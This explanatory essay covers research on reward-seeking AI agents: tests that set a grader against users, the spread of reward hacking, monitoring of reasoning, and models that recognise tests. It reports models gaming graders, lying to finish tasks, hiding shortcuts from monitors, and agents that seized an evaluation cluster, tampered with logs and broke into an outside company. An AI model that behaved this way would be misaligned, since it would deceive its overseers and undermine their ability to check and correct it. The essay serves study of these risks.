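A cheating rate measures how an agent behaves in situations like those in the test, but not why it behaves that way. An agent may avoid exploiting a loophole because the user wouldn't want it to, or because it expects the grader to detect it.

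### Setting the grader against the user

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed a test in which these motives lead to different behaviour. They make the agent believe that the grader will reward one behaviour and that its users or developers want the opposite, and observe which it does.

To teach the agent each preference, the researchers fine-tune it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if the preference were real. Stating the preferences in the prompt works badly. Many are implausible, such as a rule from OpenAI's leadership about quotation marks, so the agent may not believe them. It may also recognise the prompt as a test. The documents describe only what the grader or the user likes and never show an AI acting on it, since the agent could then just imitate what it had read.

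The first version of the experiment instilled a belief about one party at a time, and it failed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership should have ignored what anyone else wanted. But after reading that European law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, an agent that serves its users could treat the grader's preferences as evidence of what the users want.

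They therefore train two copies of the agent on opposite stories. In one, the grader prefers feature f and the user prefers the alternative. In the other, the preferences are reversed. With R for the share of programs that have the feature, the result is

gap = R(grader wants f, user doesn't) − R(user wants f, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the agent sides with the grader. Averages over many tasks use log-odds instead of shares, because a share that starts at 95% has little room to rise. An increase from 50% to 73% and one from 95% to 98% each add about 1 point of log-odds.

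The features were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice made a program better. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented European law. The results changed little across versions when the conflict didn't involve the grader. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to anything it read.

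A second experiment tested a more important choice. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete its task only by lying. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was the most honest when it believed that honesty was rewarded. A developer who tested it only under that belief would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time, and might have concluded that training had improved it.

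For the early version, both sets of documents greatly lowered the rate of broken promises. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of what the text said about the grader. Comparing the two copies should cancel most of this effect, but the researchers can't rule out that some other difference between the documents influenced the result.

Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards strengthened its tendency to favour the grader. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version trained to hack rewards.

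These results cover only coding and a few related tasks, and a model may follow graders there but not in ordinary conversation. The o3 results also come from versions that lacked the safety training a released model gets. The test takes far more work than counting how often a model cheats, because each comparison requires access to the model's weights and two copies fine-tuned on about 9,200 documents each.

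### Does learned cheating spread?

An agent that has learned to rig tests might rig only tests, or it might become less trustworthy in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues that made the second look likely. After they trained a model to write insecure code, it recommended theft as a way to make money and told a bored user to try expired medicines.

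In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar spread of misbehaviour from reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training, because they come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompt that exploiting the loophole is acceptable. A model that then exploits it is following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to defy them. Later work found that the method can still have unwanted effects outside training.

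An August 2026 follow-up by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found that bad behaviour spread less widely. They trained a version of Claude Opus on the worst training environments they could find, many with faulty or impossible tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten, the resulting "Hacker Opus" cheated readily on tasks that looked like benchmarks, but was no worse than the ordinary model on tasks with no sign of grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and placing a visible grader in its environment.

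Evans and colleagues' model seems to have learned that it was a bad character, whereas Hacker Opus seems to have learned that different rules apply under grading. This fits the results with o3, where the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. A developer who tests for harmful behaviour only in ordinary conversations could therefore miss the problem completely, so tests need to include the same harmful requests both with and without signs of a grader.

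### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and some of this reasoning refers openly to graders. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues examined reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so in some transcripts the action was the only sign that the model was targeting the grader. Mentions of reward are also ambiguous. Turner notes that an agent may write "to get higher reward" as a loose way of saying "to do well", or because it has read that AIs talk like this.

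Like other signs of hacking, an agent's written reasoning becomes less informative if it affects the reward. Suppose an agent takes shortcuts in 30 of every 100 runs and mentions them in its reasoning in 20 of those 30. If its developers penalise every mention, the agent can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or just by mentioning fewer. It might still take shortcuts in 30 runs but mention them in only 5.

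Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would then see a fall of three quarters, although the agent took as many as before. Developers who want to use the reasoning as evidence should therefore keep it out of the reward, and also count shortcuts from the agent's actions. Byrnes's proposal could have the same problem, because a reward that depends on an agent's thoughts also trains those thoughts, and may make them a worse guide to what the agent will do.

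A model's internal activity can also provide evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Researchers also found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. When they suppressed it, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been affecting what the model did.

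### Agents that recognise a test

All of these tests become weaker if the agent can tell it is being tested. Suppose an agent cheats on 10% of tasks when it believes nobody is checking and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of an evaluator's runs, the evaluator will measure a cheating rate of 1%. An honest agent that slips on 1% of all tasks would get the same result.

Tests of reward-seeking are especially vulnerable, because a reward-seeker that recognises one will do whatever it thinks the evaluators hope to see. In examples from Højmark and colleagues, one model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, and GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. Both responses would count as good behaviour, though at least the first model had the motive the test was meant to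 detect. Instilling the beliefs by fine-tuning makes models less likely to recognise the test, because the prompt no longer contains an obvious conflict.

Some agents also reason about training itself. *Misaligned!* quotes an Apollo Research finding about GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In about 1 or 2 of every 1,000 runs, the model considered, unprompted, that its current actions might become training data and change its later behaviour. Apollo is concerned because a model would need the same kind of reasoning to behave well in training just to keep its goals from changing. The quoted examples sound more reassuring, since the model's stated concern was that a bad action would make further bad actions more likely.

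### Christiano's assessment in 2026

Christiano returned to the problem in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. The introduction to the published text, by Christiano and Wiblin, gives his view that current training methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly, and nobody can yet rely on any available fix. In the first lecture, Christiano calls the fixes "promising but partial" and says developers may need to slow down or stop.

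Christiano's main evidence is an incident from July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) recounts how they looked for information that would let them beat the test, interfered with logs and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take control of anything further.

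The laboratories have made progress since then. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR, an evaluation organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The two organisations used different tasks, so the figures don't show how far the rate fell, but a move from the worst result to the best is unlikely to be due to chance.

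This progress doesn't rule out Christiano's concern. Cheating rates could be low because developers taught models to do what users want, or because they taught them which kinds of cheating graders detect. The conflicting-beliefs test could help distinguish these explanations, but the published o3 results come from models without safety training. Until someone runs the test on the models that now score best, and finds that they side with users even when they don't suspect a test, the falling rates are better evidence of how models behave under inspection than of their motives.

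Christiano told BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, that training AI with human feedback, a method he helped to invent, is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point. He put the chance that ARC's alternative succeeds closer to 10% than to 50%.
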